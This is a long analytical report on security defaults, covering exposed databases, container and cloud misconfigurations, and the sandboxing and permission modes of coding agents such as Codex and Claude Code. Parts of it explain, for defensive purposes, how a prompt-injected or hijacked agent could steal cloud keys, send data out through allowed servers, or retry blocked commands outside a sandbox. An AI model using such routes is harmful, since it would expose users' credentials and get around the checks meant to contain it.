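Elasticsearch is a database for searching text and logs. Until 2019, its passwords and encryption required a paid subscription. Elastic, the company behind it, then made them free from versions 6.8.0 and 7.1.0, but users still had to turn them on. Version 8.0, released in February 2022, turns them on automatically and generates a unique password the first time someone starts a new installation.

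In January 2017, attackers who had been emptying MongoDB servers moved on to Elasticsearch. Infosec Institute reported more than 600 victims at that early stage and roughly 35,000 installations reachable from the internet. In 2021, two years after Elasticsearch's security features became free, Security Affairs still counted 19,814 installations without any authentication, so price was evidently not the only obstacle to securing them.

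*All your (data)base are belong to us* (van Liebergen, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from after the change. It studied 60,427 servers on which a scanning service had found ransom notes between May 2021 and April 2024. Of these, 40,663 ran Elasticsearch and 18,224 ran MySQL, an older and far more common database. Relative to the number of each online in June 2024, Elasticsearch servers were between 130 and 270 times as likely as MySQL servers to have been attacked, depending on which search engine's totals are used. This estimate is rough because it compares three years of victims with the number of servers online at one moment.

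Of the infected Elasticsearch servers, 89% ran a version older than 8.0 and 11% ran 8.x. This split is not good evidence that the new default works, because few servers run version 8 at all. The researchers looked up 6,000 randomly chosen Elasticsearch servers, and only 7.6% of those with a readable version ran 8.x. Taken literally, these figures would mean that version 8 servers were somewhat more likely to be infected than servers running older versions.

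A skewed sample is a more likely explanation. Only about 1,000 of the 6,000 servers revealed a version number. Servers that require a password normally don't, so the 1,000 were probably mostly open, and the comparison would leave out well-protected version 8 servers. Van Liebergen and colleagues plausibly blame the slow adoption of version 8 for most of the problem, but their figures cannot show how much less often a version 8 server is open.

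A version 8 server doesn't always have the version 8 default either. Elastic says the automatic setup runs only when a new installation first starts, and doesn't change installations upgraded from an earlier version. Some of the 11% may therefore be upgraded installations rather than new ones whose owners removed the protection.

Since 2010, MySQL has included a script that sets strong passwords after installation, but users have to run it themselves. Of the infected MySQL servers, 98% had a version that came with the script. Few people run a version from before 2010, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the script works, but it shows that supplying the script was not enough to protect these servers.

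### Redis

antirez considered making Redis listen only locally, as MongoDB did, and decided against it. Most people run Redis on a different machine from the application that uses it, so the safe setting would have failed for them on the first day. He expected users who did not understand the danger to make Redis listen everywhere again.

His alternative was protected mode, introduced in version 3.2. If the user has set neither a password nor a listening address, Redis accepts connections from other machines but answers them only with an error message. The message explains the risk and lists several fixes, including setting a password, so users get the advice when their remote access fails.

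Redis's protected mode, which refuses outside connections by default, worked almost perfectly at first. A few months after Redis 3.2 was released, antirez found 2,429 servers running it among those listed by Shodan, and only three were open to outsiders. By 2018, though, he was reporting "tons" of exposed servers running Redis 4.0, which also has protected mode, although older versions were still more common. He concluded that a safe default reduces incidents by some percentage but doesn't make them rare if users can trivially disable it.

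A scan by Rapid7 in April 2020 shows how far things had slipped:

| Response to a stranger | Redis servers | Share |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Asked for a password | 77,050 | 75% |
| Refused because of protected mode | 9,255 | 9% |
| Answered, and gave version details | 13,590 | 13% |
| Other | 2,906 | 3% |

Rapid7 also listed the most common versions among the servers that answered. At least 6,047 of them ran version 3.2 or later, so someone had disabled protected mode or bypassed it. Setting these against the 9,255 servers on which it was still working gives

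6,047 ÷ (6,047 + 9,255) = 40%

In 2016 the equivalent figure was three in 2,429, or 0.1%. The calculation leaves out people who set a password or kept Redis off the internet, so it doesn't mean that 40% of all users removed the protection. But new installations had become a large part of the problem, making up more than half of the open servers with a listed version.

The newest count is larger still. *RediShell*, published in October 2025 by the cloud security company Wiz, reports about 330,000 Redis servers exposed to the internet, about 60,000 of them without authentication. How this compares with 2020 depends on whether the 60,000 include servers in protected mode, which refuse outside connections. If they don't, the share of exposed servers open to anyone rose from 13% in 2020 to 18%. If they do, the right comparison is with the 22% that had no password in 2020, and that share fell to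 18%.

### DeepSeek and Moltbook

AI companies have made the same mistakes, sometimes affecting users who had no setting they could change to prevent it. In January 2025, Wiz examined the public addresses of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Within minutes, it found a ClickHouse database (a type used for analysing large logs) that let anyone run commands without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems.

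Wiz looked only at what the database contained, but believed an attacker could have taken complete control of it and possibly read files from the server. DeepSeek promptly closed the access after Wiz reported it. The entries went back to 6 January, but Wiz's account doesn't establish whether anyone else had found them first.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was a slightly different case because its database was supposed to be reachable. It used Supabase, a hosting service that lets a web page query a database directly. The page contains a key that every visitor can see, which is safe as long as the developer also writes row-level security rules specifying the rows each visitor may read or change. Without these rules, any visitor can use the key to read or change the entire database.

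Moltbook had no such rules, as Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes. Its founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code. On 31 January 2026, Wiz's researchers found the key in that code and used it to retrieve the login tokens of other people's agents. The database exposed 1.5 million tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some of the conversations contained users' keys for OpenAI's services. Visitors could also edit any post. Since agents read those posts, an attacker could have used them to deliver prompt injections to thousands of agents at once.

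The repair took four rounds over about three hours. Moltbook first secured the tables that held tokens and email addresses, and then the private messages. Wiz next found that strangers could still change posts. After Moltbook fixed that, Wiz found more unprotected tables, one of which held another 29,631 email addresses. Protection that a developer must add table by table is easy to leave incomplete, even with expert help. Wiz suggested that AI coding tools turn on row-level security by default when they build a Supabase site.

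### Tests and decoys

Exposed databases remain common. A census by the Ransomnews research team, reported in Security Affairs' *The Hidden Ransomware Economy Running on Exposed Databases*, found 65,907 exposed systems between May 2021 and May 2026, 46.3% of which already had a ransom or deletion note. Morag found almost the same share among open MongoDB servers (1,416 out of 3,100). Российская газета's *Открытые базы данных нашли у тысяч российских организаций* (2026) gives one of the few rates per organisation. The security company BI.ZONE found databases that accepted direct connections from the internet at 22% of the Russian companies it examined in 2026, though some of these databases presumably asked for a password.

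Many of these databases may not matter, because they contain nothing of value. Database Trends and Applications' *No Need to Feel Insecure with MongoDB* suggests that most of the unprotected MongoDB installations were probably for testing or development. If so, leaving them open was often a reasonable way to save effort, of the kind Herley defended. Others are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, which scanners can mistake for real systems. In August 2026, Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* excluded some hosts from its count of exposed industrial control systems as probably not real. A ransom note doesn't prove that a database was real, since attackers wipe decoys too.

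Some victims, however, clearly had valuable data. CloudPets, a maker of connected toys, lost 10 gigabytes of private information from an open MongoDB server that it used for its live service. *Two exposed databases held over 3.5 billion records* (Arntz, November 2026) described open databases with stolen passwords and children's school records. Van Liebergen and colleagues traced 66 ransom payments made from the start of 2024 to 11 April, and people seldom pay for test data. But attackers hit more than 6,000 servers in March of that year alone, so the traced payments came from a small minority of victims. The others may have had backups, heard that paying was useless, or not cared about the data.

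Test systems also tend to end up in production. Elastic's *Getting started with security enabled by default in three easy steps* (2021) describes people who build a trial version with sample data and put off securing it. As the project becomes popular, more people invest in it, and it eventually goes into service with its original settings. Even a Redis server with no valuable data is useful to an attacker, who can take it over to mine cryptocurrency or attack other machines.

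The objection therefore weakens any estimate of harm based on raw counts. It weakens the evidence on defaults less, unless the share of tests and decoys changed a lot between scans. The share could have changed that much, because researchers had more reason to set up decoys once the attacks began.

### Why exposures outlast the old default

Old installations account for part of the delay. Owners have little reason to upgrade a database that works, and an upgrade may preserve the old settings, as with Elasticsearch. Owners are also slow to find out that a database is exposed. In a study of companies' internet-facing systems in the year to March 2026, reported by SecurityBrief Asia, even small businesses, the faster group, took weeks to close exposures. But when van Liebergen and colleagues put five decoy MySQL servers online with an empty administrator password, attackers wiped all five within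 27 hours, taking 14 hours on average.

New installations can reproduce the problem because people copy settings from one another. Over three months, Morag found 763 container images on Docker Hub that tell MongoDB to listen on every address. Docker Hub is a public library of container images, which are ready-made packages from which users start containers. Most of the 763 had only a few hundred downloads, but two had more than 15,000 each. Such an image exposes the database only if the user also connects the container's port to the host and lets outside traffic through. Many tutorials and copied configurations include the step that connects the port.

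The people who prepare an image choose settings for everyone who uses it, and they may have good reasons for choosing the less safe one. The official Redis image turns protected mode off. In *Bring back protected mode*, itamarhaber (April 2020) asked the image's maintainers to restore it. One maintainer agreed with the aim but replied that protected mode accepts connections only from the same machine, and each container normally counts as a separate machine. With protected mode on, an application in one container could not use Redis in another, though that is the usual reason for running Redis in a container.

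The maintainer proposed changing protected mode to accept connections from private network addresses and refuse those from public ones. This would have blocked strangers without breaking ordinary use, but it required a change to Redis itself. In June 2022 he was still asking whether anyone had made progress. In October 2025, SecurityWeek reported that the official Redis container image still required no password by default, on the assumption that users would keep it off the internet. By then, according to Wiz, 57% of cloud environments installed Redis from container images.

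## Containers and cloud accounts

Developers most often recommend containers for isolating agents. Containers are easy to weaken because whoever starts one decides what it can reach, or copies someone else's decision, as users of the MongoDB and Redis images did. Docker, the best-known program for running containers, gives each one reasonable protection by default, but a single option can remove most of it.

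### How a container loses its protection

On Linux, the administrator account, root, can read and change anything. Programs in a Docker container run as root unless the developer arranges otherwise, as *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021) explains. Root inside a container is weaker than root on the host, because Linux divides root's powers into units called capabilities, and Docker withholds many of them. *Analysis of Docker Security* (2015) cites the power to change network settings, which a container rarely needs because Docker sets up the network before the container starts. An attacker may still break out of the container, for instance through a flaw in the kernel it shares with the host. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *KubeCap* that root in the container may then become root on the host, unless the system uses user namespaces, a Linux feature that maps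 root in the container to an ordinary account outside it.

Privileged mode gives a container nearly all the powers that Docker normally withholds. Some programs, such as tools that manage disks, need it. But according to Liu and colleagues, developers often grant excessive privileges to avoid working out which permission a program is missing.

A container can access the host's files only if the user shares ("mounts") a folder. *Use of Docker for deployment and testing of astronomy software* (2017) reports that developers of an experimental container found that anyone who shared a host folder with it could edit the host's files as root. Docker was working as designed, since the user had chosen what to share. A coding agent usually needs only the project folder, but a user who shares the whole home folder also gives it the passwords and keys saved there.

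Docker's background service runs as root and takes commands through a control socket, a special file on the host. Any program with access to this socket can tell the service to start another container with any settings, so sharing the socket with a container effectively gives that container control of the host. People share it for practical reasons, such as letting an agent build and test its own containers.

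A container with unrestricted network access can send data anywhere and contact nearby machines. By default, Docker puts new containers on a shared network, where unrelated containers can reach one another. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) examined applications for Kubernetes, the standard system for running containers across a group of machines. It found 634 network misconfigurations that could help an attacker move from one application to another. After the researchers reported the problems, developers fixed more than thirty applications. The fixes also protect people who install those applications later and never look at the network settings.

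Docker containers run as root with open network access by default. Users have to add privileged mode, shared folders and access to the control socket themselves. The evidence about defaults so far suggests that root and open network access would be far more common than these other three settings.

### How common the weaker settings are

Most measurements come from companies that sell security tools and count the settings in their customers' systems. One of them, Sysdig, sells monitoring for containers and cloud accounts. Its *2021 Container Security and Usage Report* found that 58% of its customers' containers ran as root, and Sysdig (2022) put the share at 76% a year later. The company suggested that containers had spread to organisations whose security practices had not caught up.

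The rise from 58% to 76% could, however, come from a handful of busy customers, because a customer that starts thousands of short jobs a day adds far more containers to the count than one that runs a few containers for months. Sysdig's *2024 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* found that 70% of containers lasted five minutes or less.

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by counting projects. They checked whether each of 150 open-source projects that run containers on Kubernetes had any configuration file that limited what the containers could do.

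| What at least one file configures | Projects | Share |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Any security settings for the container | 80 | 53% |
| Capabilities | 38 | 25% |
| Removal of all default capabilities | 29 | 19% |

Three quarters of the projects kept the default capabilities. Of the 38 that changed them, 29 chose the strictest starting point, removing every capability and adding back only what the program needed. The true coverage is probably lower than the figure in the table, because one file was enough for a project to count. In ten projects that the researchers analysed in detail, an average of 55% of the programs' capabilities were unnecessary.

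Privileged mode is harder to measure. Tech Edition (2025) reports that Tenable, which sells tools for detecting security weaknesses, found that 44% of organisations run privileged containers. An organisation counts even if only one of its thousands of containers is privileged, and that one may need the privileges. The share of containers that are privileged could therefore be tiny, so comparing this figure with Sysdig's 76% can't show whether people change defaults less often than they keep them.

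The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published an analysis of scans of more than 10,000 Kubernetes clusters. Every cluster had at least one misconfiguration, so the checklist is too strict to separate careful owners from careless ones. The analysis also found a high-severity problem in 65% of clusters, and privileged containers were among the five most common faults.

It is unclear which way drawing on vendors' customers biases these numbers. People who pay for a security tool should be more careful than average, and the tool has also pointed out their mistakes. But vendors have a commercial reason to lead with their most alarming results. They do also publish good news. Wiz's *Kubernetes Security Report* (2025), based on more than 200,000 cloud accounts, found that the number of internet-facing workloads with severe vulnerabilities had halved since the previous edition. A preview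 of the same research, Wiz's *Securing the Container Frontier* (2025), mentions a significant drop in high-privilege containers but gives no rate.

Experience does not seem to eliminate the most serious mistakes. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) analysed 2,662 security misconfigurations that developers reported on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and compared young projects with mature ones. Some operational problems became rarer as projects matured, but critical security misconfigurations often persisted or came back.

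In the same study, language models repaired faulty configurations and a conventional program checked that the results were well formed. Together they reached 98.5% accuracy. Liu and colleagues also generate minimal permissions automatically. If tools like these become common, configuring a container correctly may no longer be the difficult step, though someone would still have to decide to run the tools.

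### Control interfaces on the internet

An attacker who can send commands to the software that runs the containers doesn't need to break out of one. In Kubernetes, those commands go through a program called the API server. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) covers thousands of organisations that use Datadog's monitoring and security products. It found that the API server was reachable from the internet in almost half of the clusters in Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, 41% in Microsoft's and two thirds in Google's. Datadog attributes this to insecure default configurations.

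Tenable's figure, again according to Tech Edition, is higher, at 78% of organisations. The two are compatible, because an organisation with several clusters needs only one exposed server to count. If each cluster has an even chance of exposure, an organisation with two clusters has at least one exposed with probability

1 − 0.5² = 0.75

Tech Edition adds that 41% of those organisations allow inbound traffic from the internet, which would mean an outsider could connect at about 32% of all organisations (0.78 × 0.41).

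An exposed API server normally still requires credentials, like an exposed database with a password, so its owner has lost only one layer of protection. But attackers test the remaining layer quickly. Wiz found that new clusters faced their first attack attempt within 18 minutes on Microsoft's service and 28 minutes on Amazon's.

In February 2018 the security company RedLock reported that Tesla had left its Kubernetes console, a web page for managing the cluster, open to the internet without a password. Attackers had already found it and were using Tesla's machines to mine cryptocurrency. One container also held keys to Tesla's Amazon account, which included a storage bucket with vehicle data. Anyone who controls the console can start new containers and read the settings of existing ones, so the attackers did not need to break any container's isolation.

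Docker's control interface carries a similar risk on a single machine. By default, it takes commands only through the local socket, so strangers can reach it only if somebody has opened it, usually to manage the machine from elsewhere. If it requires no credentials, anyone who reaches it can control the host. Attacks can also come from inside the network. *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* describes one in which someone takes over a container, finds an open Docker port nearby and uses it to run a malicious script. Datadog Security Labs' *The State of Cloud Security in 2024* (2024) includes an item on attackers using Docker Swarm, Docker's feature for managing many machines as a group.

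Scans can count exposed Docker interfaces but, as with other free software, can't show what share of users expose one. People who follow the usual advice and run an agent in a local container rarely face this risk. It arises mainly when people move the agent to a rented server and want to control it remotely.

### Amazon's storage buckets

Cloud accounts have their own access limits, and Amazon has changed the default for two of them. Each change applied only to resources created from a known date onward, which makes the changes something like natural experiments.

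Buckets, the online folders in Amazon's S3 storage service, were private by default even before April 2023, the date often given for that change. Datadog explains that owners frequently made private buckets public by accident. The rules that control access are complicated, and Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) suggests that teams loosen them after too many "access denied" errors.

In April 2023, Amazon also began turning on Block Public Access by default for new buckets. This setting overrides any rule that would make a bucket public, so owners now have to turn it off before they can open one. Amazon's web console already turned it on by default, so the change mainly affected buckets created with scripts and other tools.

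Microsoft made a comparable change in November 2023 for new storage accounts on Azure, its cloud service. Datadog's yearly studies allow a comparison:

| Year | Public buckets, Amazon | Covered by a block, Amazon | Public storage, Azure | Covered by a block, Azure |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 2022 | 2% | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 73% | 5% | – |
| 2024 | 1.48% | 79% | 2.6% | 42% |
| 2025 | – | – | 1.3% | 58% |

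The Azure figures for 2025 come from Datadog Security Labs (2025). For Amazon that year, *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025) reports only that adoption of blocks was levelling off.

Amazon's public share barely responded to the new default. The fall from 2% to 1.5% spans April 2023, but the earlier figure is rounded and comes from about 600 organisations instead of thousands. Over the following year, with the new default in force throughout, the share was flat. Suppose the number of buckets grew by 20% in that year (an invented figure) and nobody made a new one public. Even if no owner closed an old public bucket, the share would have fallen to

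1.5% ÷ 1.2 = 1.25%

Since it stayed near 1.5%, people probably went on creating public buckets, unless Datadog's mix of customers changed enough to hide the improvement.

Many of those buckets are presumably public on purpose, for example to serve images and downloads on websites. According to ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively* (2025), Tenable found sensitive data in 9% of publicly accessible cloud storage. If the same were true of Amazon's public buckets, about one bucket in 750 would be public and contain sensitive data (0.0148 × 0.09 = 0.13%). The block is meant to prevent these cases, but even a large drop in their number would barely change the count of all public buckets.

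On Azure, the public share halved in each of the two years after Microsoft's change. The new default can't easily explain all of that either, because it didn't change existing accounts. For new private storage alone to halve the public share, total storage would have had to double every year. It seems more likely that owners also closed old storage, or that Datadog's sample changed. Datadog cites the bucket and Azure figures as evidence that secure defaults are "extremely powerful", a claim the Azure figures support better than Amazon's do.

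### The metadata service and Capital One

Amazon's other change was to the instance metadata service, a local address where a program on a server rented from Amazon can request information about that server. The reply can include temporary keys to the customer's Amazon account, which let the program read a storage bucket, for example, without anyone storing a password on the machine. In the original version, a single plain web request was enough to get the keys.

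That is a problem for any application that fetches web addresses for its users. Through server-side request forgery, an attacker can trick the application into requesting the metadata service's address and passing back the reply, which includes the keys. The second version of the service, IMDSv2, requires the program to obtain a token first, through a kind of request that an attacker usually cannot trick an application into making. But the two versions can run side by side, and Datadog Security Labs' *EC2 instance without IMDSv2 enforced* stresses that customers have to enforce version 2 to be protected, because merely enabling it leaves version 1 available.

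In 2019 an attacker used request forgery to steal the data of about 106 million people from Capital One, a US bank that kept its records on Amazon's servers. In a letter quoted in Datadog's 2022 study, Senator Ron Wyden asked Amazon whether the technique had played a part and pointed out that experts had warned about the flaw for years. Amazon released IMDSv2 in November 2019, about four months after the bank disclosed the breach.

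It would be hard to find a security setting with better publicity. Customers now had a free fix and a famous example of what could happen without it. Datadog's figures show how many of its customers' servers enforced the new version:

| Year | Servers enforcing IMDSv2 |
| :- | -: |
| 2022 | 7% |
| 2023 | 21% |
| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | about half |

In September 2022, nearly three years after the release, 95% of organisations still had at least one unprotected server. Datadog attributed this to the lack of a secure default. Datadog (2023) reported that adoption had tripled to 21%, and Datadog Security Labs' *From detection to enforcement* still described adoption as a problem at 32%. The figure for 2025 comes from Tafani-Dereeper.

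The growth after 2022 coincided with changes to the defaults. Late that year Amazon let machine images, the templates from which servers start, enforce version 2 automatically, and turned this on for its own Amazon Linux 2023. In March 2024 it added a setting that enforces version 2 on all future servers in a geographic region.

Newer servers were more likely to enforce version 2, which is some evidence that the changes helped. In September 2024, 42% of servers less than two weeks old enforced it, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. Part of that gap may be because owners who replace their servers often are more careful in other ways. Even among the new servers, 58% were unprotected. Whether a new server was safe depended on which image the customer had picked, or on whether an administrator had found the regional setting. That setting is also opt-in, but it requires one administrator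 to act once instead of every developer acting every time.

Inconvenience does not explain most of the missing protection. Datadog found that 70% of servers had used only version 2 during the previous two weeks. These must include the 32% that enforced it. The owners of the other 38%, which make up 56% of the unprotected servers (38 ÷ 68), could have blocked the old version without disrupting anything that ran in that period. A few may have had a monthly job that still needed the old version, but that can hardly account for so many. Herley's defence of people who ignore advice fits poorly here, unless owners were put off by the effort of finding out that the change was safe.

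Adoption was also uneven. In 2024, 22% of organisations enforced version 2 on none of their servers and 23% on all of them. The average organisation enforced it on 47% of its servers, but only 32% of all servers had it enforced, so organisations with many servers must have enforced it on a smaller share than those with few. Houston Hopkins, a cloud security specialist quoted in the study, attributed most of the improvement to Amazon's safer defaults and expected enforcement to level off soon, but it had not levelled off a year later.

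Customers of Google Cloud and Azure had nothing to adopt, because both services enforced comparable protections by default.

The metadata service can also undo part of a container's isolation. Datadog Security Labs' *Misconfiguration Spotlight* (2023) warns that the Amazon Linux 2023 image, which is safer in other respects, lets containers on the server reach the service. Enforcing version 2 stops outsiders who can only trick an application into making a request, but a hijacked agent running inside the container can request the required token itself. It might then collect the server's keys to the cloud account even without access to the host's files.

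The damage the keys allow depends on the permissions the owner has given the server. In 2024, Datadog found that the servers in 10% of Amazon's Kubernetes clusters had dangerously broad permissions, such as full administrator access or the right to read every bucket. A comparable problem affected 15% of Google's clusters. In 6% of all Google's clusters, the cause was a default account that the owner had left in place.

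### Other cloud defaults

Long-lived keys for AI services are a more recent example. These keys never expire, so a thief can use a stolen one until someone notices. Azure creates them automatically when a customer sets up its AI service, and Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) found that 97% of organisations left them in place. By comparison, 17% of organisations using Bedrock, Amazon's AI service, used its long-lived keys. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Azure figure includes keys that nobody has ever used, though unused keys can still leak.

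Sysdig also found in 2024 that new tools and applications in its customers' accounts came with excessive permissions by default, and that owners rarely changed them. People and programs together used only 2% of the permissions they had.

Opt-in protections are sometimes more widely used than this. Amazon's Kubernetes service keeps an audit log of the commands it receives only if the customer turns logging on, and almost three quarters of the clusters in Datadog's 2024 sample had it on. Datadog sells software that analyses such logs, so its customers are much more likely than other people to want them. Datadog's latest study found that the share of organisations using data perimeters, optional rules that reject requests from unexpected places even when the key is valid, rose from 40% to 55% in a year. Most of them applied the rules to individual buckets, and only 2.3% used service control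 policies, which can cover many accounts at once.

### Who is at fault when a cloud account leaks

Amazon divides work with its customers under what it calls a shared responsibility model. Amazon looks after the buildings, the hardware and the software that provides the service, while customers look after what they run on it and how they configure it. Some division like this makes sense because Amazon can't tell whether a particular storage bucket is supposed to be public. Pi's developers similarly leave the sandbox to the user.

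The Capital One breach is an awkward case for the model. Amazon told Senator Wyden that the attack succeeded because of a firewall the bank had misconfigured and permissions that were probably broader than it intended. The model makes the customer responsible for both. But the attacker got the keys from Amazon's metadata service, and Capital One had no safer version to switch to at the time. *Enforcing IMDSv2*, a guide from Binadox, which sells cloud management software, begins with the customer's duty to configure things properly, but then calls the original service's lack of authentication a "design choice" that "created a significant security liability".

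The often-repeated claim that 99% of cloud security failures are the customer's fault comes from a forecast by Gartner, a research and advisory firm. In 2015 Gartner predicted that customers would be at fault in 95% of cloud security failures through 2020, and in 2019 it predicted 99% through 2025.

As other companies repeat forecasts like this, people start to treat them as evidence. Sysdig (2023) supported its argument about misconfiguration with Gartner's prediction that poor management of identities and access would cause 75% of security failures by 2023. The same report included data from Sysdig's customers' accounts, which showed that people other than administrators used only 10% of their permissions. That figure measures excess permissions, but it can't show what share of breaches they caused.

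Other figures are broadly consistent with this but measure different things. ITPro reports Wiz's finding that basic mistakes cause 80% of cloud breaches. Red Hat's *2026 State of Cloud Native Security* (2026), a survey with 600 responses, found that misconfigured infrastructure or services were the most frequently reported type of incident, at 78%. Red Hat sells a Kubernetes platform, and its survey depends on what people remembered and were willing to admit. Google Cloud, cited in Datadog's 2026 study, estimates that 44.5% of cloud incidents in the first half of 2026 began with an attacker exploiting a software vulnerability. These figures can all be right, because failing to install an available fix is also a basic mistake.

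Gartner's forecast may have been roughly correct, if "the customer's fault" means that the customer could have prevented the failure by changing something. The shared responsibility model makes this nearly true by definition, because it assigns to the customer everything the customer can change. But the provider may still have been able to prevent the same failure more easily. For example, customers who left the metadata service at its default settings were exposed on Amazon but protected on Google Cloud and Azure. Individual carelessness is a poor explanation for a fault shared by 93% of servers.

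A better test would be to count how many of a set of real breaches would still have happened under a different default. None of the figures above come from such a test. It would also have to count failures in the tools that providers give customers to check their own setups. Hacking the Cloud (2025), a review of the year in cloud security, recommends a conference talk on how Amazon's tooling can leave public buckets undetected. A customer who followed the advice to use such a tool could still have been exposed.

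Providers have a legitimate reason to move slowly, since a new default can break working systems. In 2024, 30% of Amazon's servers had used the old metadata service within the previous two weeks. Shutting it off overnight could have stopped programs on any of them, even though customers were using the service as Amazon designed it. That justifies leaving old servers alone, at least for a while. It applies much less to new servers, where nothing is running yet, but in 2025 Tafani-Dereeper reported that newly created servers still often accepted both the old and new versions of the service.

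## The isolation that coding agents ship with

Coding agents differ in their defaults as much as cloud providers do. In July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues examined the source code of eleven agents and recorded what limits each one. The table covers eight of those agents plus Claude Cowork, and shows what a new user gets without changing any settings. For Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent), it also draws on the companies' documentation. The last column covers bypass mode, in which the agent acts without permission prompts.

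| Agent | Isolation | Who approves actions | What bypass mode removes |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Codex CLI | On | The user, for anything outside the sandbox | The prompts and the sandbox |
| Claude Code | Optional | Mostly a second model | The prompts, including those for leaving the sandbox |
| Gemini CLI | Optional | The user | The prompts |
| OpenCode (Anomaly) | Absent | Nobody for most actions inside the project folder, the user outside it | There are few prompts to remove |
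| Mistral Vibe (Mistral AI) | Absent | The user, except for read-only commands | The prompts |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | Optional | The user, for commands that look dangerous | The prompts, but not a block on twelve destructive command patterns |
| Pi | Absent | Nobody | There is nothing to remove |
| OpenHands | Depends on where the user runs it | The user, for all, risky or no actions, depending on the policy | The prompts |
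| Claude Cowork | On | The user, for some actions | Not the virtual machine, which is always on |

Of the agents in the table, only Codex and Cowork isolate the agent for everyone who accepts the defaults. The rows for OpenCode, Mistral Vibe, Hermes, Pi and OpenHands describe the code as of July 2026, and some of these agents may have changed since. OpenCode's developers, for instance, were already working on a second permission system that denies actions by default.

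Gemini CLI is hard to classify because it has two sandboxes. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, users turn on the sandbox around the whole program themselves. The guide explains how to switch off the second sandbox, which is around individual tools, but doesn't state whether it is on by default. The row matters to fewer people than it once did, because Google ended Gemini CLI's service for consumers in June 2026 and kept it for companies with licences.

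Claude Code's row has changed most. Claude Code used to ask the user about each edit or command, and still does in what is now called Manual mode. By November 2026, Anthropic had made auto mode the default in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks actions instead of the user. Codex offers a similar reviewer as an option, but according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it reviews only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox. Claude Code has no sandbox by default, so a harmful command that the second model wrongly approves runs with the user's full permissions.

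Neither asking the user for approval nor leaving it to an AI reviewer works very well. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents, including Codex and Cowork, and found that they often made users choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer that offered little transparency or control. They also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from research papers. None fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

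Bypass modes differ in how much protection they remove. Codex's short `--yolo` option removes the sandbox along with the approval prompts, although a separate option turns off only the prompts. Someone who just wants fewer interruptions can lose the isolation by picking the wrong one. Hermes keeps blocking a few catastrophic commands, such as wiping the disk, even in bypass mode. It also locks the bypass setting when the program starts, so a prompt injection can't switch it on later. But unlike a sandbox, which limits every command, a list of forbidden commands stops only those its developers thought of.

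### How a sandbox confines a command

On Linux, Codex runs commands through bubblewrap, a tool that gives a program its own restricted view of the computer. Bubblewrap makes all files read-only except those in the project folder and some temporary folders. It also gives the command a private network with no connection to the outside. A script can't escape these limits by calling another script. On a Mac, Codex gets a similar result from Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing system, and on Windows it runs commands under an account token with fewer rights.

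Some files stay read-only even inside the project folder, including Codex's own settings and the folder where Git, the version-control program, keeps its data. Anthropic protects similar files in Claude Code, explaining that a command able to edit them could grant itself permissions or plant code that later runs outside the sandbox.

If a command tries to write elsewhere or use the network, the kernel blocks it and the command fails. Codex needs the user's approval to run it with more access. To avoid repeated approval requests, the user can add another writable folder, which OpenAI recommends for work across several directories. Users can also write a rule that lets one particular command run outside the sandbox, which weakens isolation less than removing the sandbox altogether.

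Claude Code's optional sandbox also relies on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, but commands inside it can connect only to a proxy, a program that runs outside the sandbox on the user's computer and checks each server's name against a list of allowed servers. The list starts empty. In Manual mode, the user decides whether to add a server when a command first needs it. In auto mode, the agent names the servers that each command needs, and the second model reviews them together with the command.

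Suppose a user turns on this sandbox, asks Claude Code to install a software package that contains malicious code, and allows access to the package registry, which the installation needs. The malicious code can change files in the project folder, but it can't add itself to the programs that start when the user logs in, because those settings are outside the folder. It can read the user's cloud keys, because the sandbox by default allows reads of almost the whole computer and has no built-in list of credential files to block. It can't send the keys to the attacker's own server, because the user hasn't allowed that server. But it could try to send them out through the registry, much as the attack on Cowork used Anthropic's own servers.

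File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that without network limits a hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys, and that without file limits it could easily escape the sandbox and regain network access. Gemini CLI's default sandbox on a Mac confines writes to the project folder but leaves the network open, so a hijacked agent could still send out anything it can read, even when the user has switched the sandbox on.

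If a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model may also retry it outside. In Manual mode the user decides whether to allow the retry, in auto mode the second model decides, and in bypass mode nobody does. Allow rules, which are saved settings that let the agent run a class of commands without asking, also cover these retries. Someone who once allowed every use of `curl`, a common download tool, has therefore also allowed it to run outside the sandbox. A strict setting turns the retries off, but the user has to find it. Sandboxes that were enabled correctly have also had flaws.

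### Why Cowork got a virtual machine

Anthropic treated Claude Code and Cowork differently because it expected different users. In its account of how it contains its products, Anthropic describes the average Claude Code user as a developer who can read shell commands and already runs code from untrusted sources several times a week. Such a user has a fair chance of judging a permission prompt correctly. Claude Code therefore launched with permission to read files freely, but it had to ask before changing files, running commands or using the network. Within weeks, users were tiring of the prompts. Anthropic then added the sandbox, which was still off by default in October 2026.

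Anthropic argues that the isolation boundary for Cowork's office users should be absolute and always on, because it doesn't expect them to judge a command such as `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes temporary files.

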